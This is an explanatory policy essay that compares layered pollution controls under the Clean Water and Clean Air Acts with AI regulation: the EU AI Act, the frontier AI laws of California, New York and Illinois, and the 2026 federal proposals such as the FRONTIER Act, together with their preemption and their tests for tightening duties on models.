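Water permits contain the stricter of two limits, one based on technology and the other on what the river can tolerate. If the technology-based limit for a sewage works is 30 milligrams of oxygen-depleting waste per litre but the river can tolerate only 12, the official writes 12 into the permit. If the river could tolerate 50, the limit would stay at 30, because the technology-based limit applies however clean the river is.

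Under EPA's rules, officials must add the stricter limit if a discharge has a "reasonable potential" to cause or contribute to a violation of the river's standard, even if the river still meets that standard. Permits last up to five years, so officials should repeat this check at each renewal. However, an old permit often stays in force while its renewal is pending.

**Toxic air pollutants** have limits that EPA sets in two stages. The technology-based limit comes first. Within eight years EPA must assess the danger that remains, and tighten the limit if it doesn't protect people with an "ample margin of safety". For a pollutant that causes cancer, EPA estimates the risk to the most exposed person. Suppose that person would breathe 4 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime, and each microgram adds a cancer risk of 5 in a million:

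4 × 5 in a million = 20 in a million

EPA must consider further cuts when the risk is above 1 in a million. But it generally accepts risks of up to about 100 in a million if further cuts would cost too much, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach in 2008.

This order let EPA start cutting emissions before it understood the danger well. The second-stage review has been slow, though, and environmental groups have repeatedly had to sue EPA over missed deadlines. Congress provided a fallback for delay only in the first stage. If EPA was 18 months late with a technology-based standard, plants had to apply for individual limits.

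Large new plants in areas with clean air must use the best available controls, and they share a cap on how much the local air may worsen. For the particles EPA calls PM10, daily readings in most of these areas may rise by 30 micrograms per cubic metre above a baseline. If the baseline is 60, the ceiling is 90, even though the national standard is 150. A plant that adds 20 leaves 10 for the next one. In the largest national parks, the permitted rise is 8.

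The 1990 law set a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants, which eventually limited the total to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the plants emitted in 1980. A technology-based limit usually restricts emissions per unit of fuel, so the total can still grow as the country burns more fuel. The cap prevented this by limiting the total itself. Companies could trade permits to decide where to make the cuts, but each plant still had to meet the limit that protected its local air, however many permits it held.

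### When one layer cancels another

Adding a second limit doesn't always reduce pollution. The law professor Dan Farber argues in Legal Planet's *A Design Flaw in the Clean Air Act* that national standards for new plants don't improve air quality wherever the ambient standards are working.

Suppose a state's factories emit 1,000 tons of a pollutant, and the state must cut the total to 900. A company plans a new factory that would emit 20 tons without controls, or 10 with the controls the national standard requires.

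| | New factory | Older factories may emit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the national standard** | 20 tons | 880 tons | 900 tons |
| **With the national standard** | 10 tons | 890 tons | 900 tons |

Total emissions are the same because the state has let its older factories emit 10 tons more. It may also have lost the chance to make the 10-ton cut wherever it was cheapest.

The argument fails if the state wouldn't have met its target anyway. If it will only cut its older factories' emissions to 950 tons, the total is 970 tons without the national standard and 960 with it. The argument also fails where the air is already clean. A state that could allow 1,500 tons and emits only 1,000 has no cuts to relax, so the better controls on the new factory reduce total emissions. And the argument doesn't apply to pollutants without an ambient standard, such as toxic chemicals.

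Farber accepts these exceptions and suspects that Congress was hedging because it doubted the states' plans. One reader, who had gone to court over such plans in Texas, replied that states had never controlled pollution too much. The long record of missed ozone deadlines supports this. Another reader pointed out that better technology at new plants can make stricter targets affordable later. The example leaves out this effect because it holds the target fixed.

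The argument is strongest under a hard cap. If a state forced a power plant to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 100 tons, the plant's owner could sell 100 spare permits to a plant upwind. In 2000 New York passed a law that took away the money its power companies made from such sales to upwind states. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2003 because it interfered with the national market.

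AI law has no cap on total harm, so a stricter duty on one developer doesn't automatically allow another to cause more harm. That would change if a government adopted a fixed budget for AI risk, since one company's safer model would free part of the budget for another's riskier one. A milder version of this problem could already arise, because an employer that knows a developer has tested its model may check its own hiring results less carefully. Legislators can reduce this danger by not accepting the developer's tests as a substitute for the employer's.

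### Models and uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets one group of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses. A company that trains a model and also sells a hiring tool built on it must meet both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and commitments on frontier AI, finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state. The American laws concentrate on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

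The two sets of duties connect through the information that developers share with firms building on their models. A developer must give these firms enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers that sign the code of practice also promise to answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

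The software firm behind the recruiting tool discussed earlier might learn from the developer's documentation that the model's training text was mostly American, and decide to test how the tool ranks applicants with foreign degrees. But the developer doesn't have to test the model for hiring bias. The developer of an open-source model doesn't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, so a firm that builds on a small open model may have to find the model's weaknesses on its own.

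Much less information has to travel the other way. Once the duties on high-risk uses apply, the software firm will have to report serious incidents to a national authority. Firms can also complain to the AI Office about a model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the Office about a model. The Commission may then investigate and order the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but no set number of incidents obliges it to do so.

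### State laws side by side

In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) treats the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as parts of one regime. California's law set the basic transparency duties, New York's added an office to oversee them, and Illinois's added an audit requirement. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with the EU's data protection law.

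The stricter rule could govern incident reporting, as it does in a water permit. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. A developer covered by all three can meet these deadlines by filing every report within 72 hours, except that California requires a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger.

State laws on uses don't combine with the frontier laws in the same way. Illinois regulates both frontier models and AI in hiring, and California will do so from January 2027. But if investigators find that a model has made dozens of hiring tools biased, the model's developer doesn't have to change its safety framework, because the framework only has to address catastrophic risk. The firms that make the tools can read the public report that California requires with a new frontier model. That report lists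 the model's intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't have to cover bias.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Dunne says this one helped narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas.

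Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would turn most of the three states' frontier duties into federal law and make large developers hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use AI.

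Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains why the line between development and use would be hard to draw. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public. But if its law required a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release, a court might decide that the law regulated development. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

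Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaces too many state laws. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He wants a federal law mainly because the Commerce Department can write and administer detailed rules in a way that no state agency can. California, for instance, couldn't stop xAI from complying with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices.

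**The FRONTIER Act** is a revised version of the draft's provisions on frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. It has three tiers:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
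| Large developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and over $50 million of revenue in three years | Also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and over $5 billion of revenue in three years | Also hire a licensed body to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, something none of the three states does. The spending test is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But the start-up imagined earlier, which spent $1.5 billion on training and sold almost nothing, would still avoid the heavier duties because of the revenue test.

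A more serious weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that the official could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 but never lower it. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous capability requires, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below the threshold, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The official could therefore exempt more developers but couldn't extend the law to those whose models no longer reach the threshold.

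The bill would displace fewer state laws than the draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states couldn't impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether existing duties would be displaced, although the summary lists the three states' laws as the clause's target. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal law.

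The FRONTIER Act is not close to becoming law. It went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for frontier AI in the autumn. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the states' laws with a single statute.

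Democrats will control the House from January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported in November that the party was preparing many bills on AI systems and data centres. The bills are still plans, and President Trump could veto any that pass.

### Federal minimum or federal replacement

Congress gave states more power over pollution from factories than from new cars. States may set stricter limits on factories than the federal government does, but not looser ones. They generally can't set their own emission standards for new cars, because manufacturers didn't want to build a different car for each state.

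California is the exception, since it was regulating exhaust before Congress did. EPA must normally grant the state a waiver if its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. Other states may copy California's standards but can't write their own, so carmakers never face more than two sets. The arrangement also let California try stricter rules first.

In 2025 Congress cancelled the waiver that allowed California to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and the state's legal challenge is pending. In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, so that the Senate could cancel them by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. That law generally lets Congress cancel an agency's rules but not its orders in individual cases, and EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s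 Zeldin may have misled Congress*).

In a preliminary ruling on September 2, a federal judge blocked the move, finding that California was likely to win. If EPA eventually succeeds, California would indefinitely lose the power to regulate exhaust, and a later president couldn't easily restore it, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*.

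An AI model is like a car in that its developer usually sells the same one throughout the country. A use of AI such as hiring happens in a particular place, as a factory's pollution does. This is a reasonable case for the FRONTIER Act's division between national rules on models and state rules on uses.

The case is weaker than it was for cars. Building two kinds of engine is expensive, but the frontier laws mostly require documents, so a developer can write one framework that satisfies all three states. Different rules would become a real burden if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited, or if each required its own tests.

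If a federal rule replaces state laws, everyone also depends on that rule being good. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. If the Commerce Department then wrote weak rules or failed to enforce them, no state could write better ones. A waiver would partly solve this, but California's experience suggests that states shouldn't have to rely on a federal agency's permission. Congress could instead let states exceed the federal minimum without permission, or let the ban on state laws expire unless Congress votes to renew it, as the June draft would have done after three years.

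### When harm in use should change the duties on a model

AI law has no test for when evidence of harm must lead to a stricter duty at the source, although pollution law has had one for decades. An official who finds that a river can't absorb a factory's waste must tighten the factory's permit. Nobody has a similar obligation when a model keeps causing problems in the products built on it.

| Rule | Evidence | What follows |
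|---|---|---|
| **Water permit** | The discharge could push the river over its standard | The official must set a stricter limit |
| **Toxic air review** | The remaining cancer risk exceeds 1 in a million | EPA must consider a stricter limit |
| **EU AI Act** | Serious concern about a systemic risk | The Commission may order the developer to reduce it |
| **State frontier laws** | The developer's own yearly review | The developer decides whether to change its framework |
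| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | An imminent catastrophic risk | The licensed auditor must alert the Secretary of Commerce, who may restrict the model |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining the two approaches, since the Secretary could suspend a model completely or restrict it only for particular uses or customers. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewals would require new evidence. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's output, so a developer could not use distillation to avoid the order.

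But this power covers only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines much as California does, so biased hiring and sexual deepfakes would not qualify. For lesser problems, the bill would require rules on when a developer must take corrective action in response to a licensed auditor's findings. Those rules might provide part of what is missing, but only for catastrophic risks at very large developers.

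A written test would protect developers as well as the public. Without a settled test, the government has to improvise. On June 12, 2026, after officials became concerned about a vulnerability in Anthropic's Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes no firm position on whether the danger justified this, but objects that the government used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

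Such a test is easiest to imagine for common harms. Suppose 40 firms sell hiring software, and half of them build on the same model. After its developer updates it, 6 of those 20 tools fail the four-fifths test for bias, compared with 1 of the other 20. If the model made no difference, at least six of the seven failures would still fall in that group by chance about 5 percent of the time. The result would be a good reason to make the developer investigate, though it wouldn't prove that the model caused the failures. The developer could run identical applications through the old and new versions, and if the new one caused the gap, the law could require a correction within, say, 60 days. The regulator would first need every vendor to report which model and version it uses, which few laws now require.

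Rare and severe harms need a different test, because waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting for a disaster. The law could instead impose a stricter duty after a near miss, such as the theft of a model's weights or an outside tester repeatedly getting past its filters. If the developer has already published the weights, the stricter duty can only apply to its next model.

Any such test also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. EPA's late reviews of toxic pollutants suggest that a regulator's duty to act may not be enough. Congress could set a stricter default, such as an independent test before the developer's next release, that takes effect if the regulator hasn't decided within six months.
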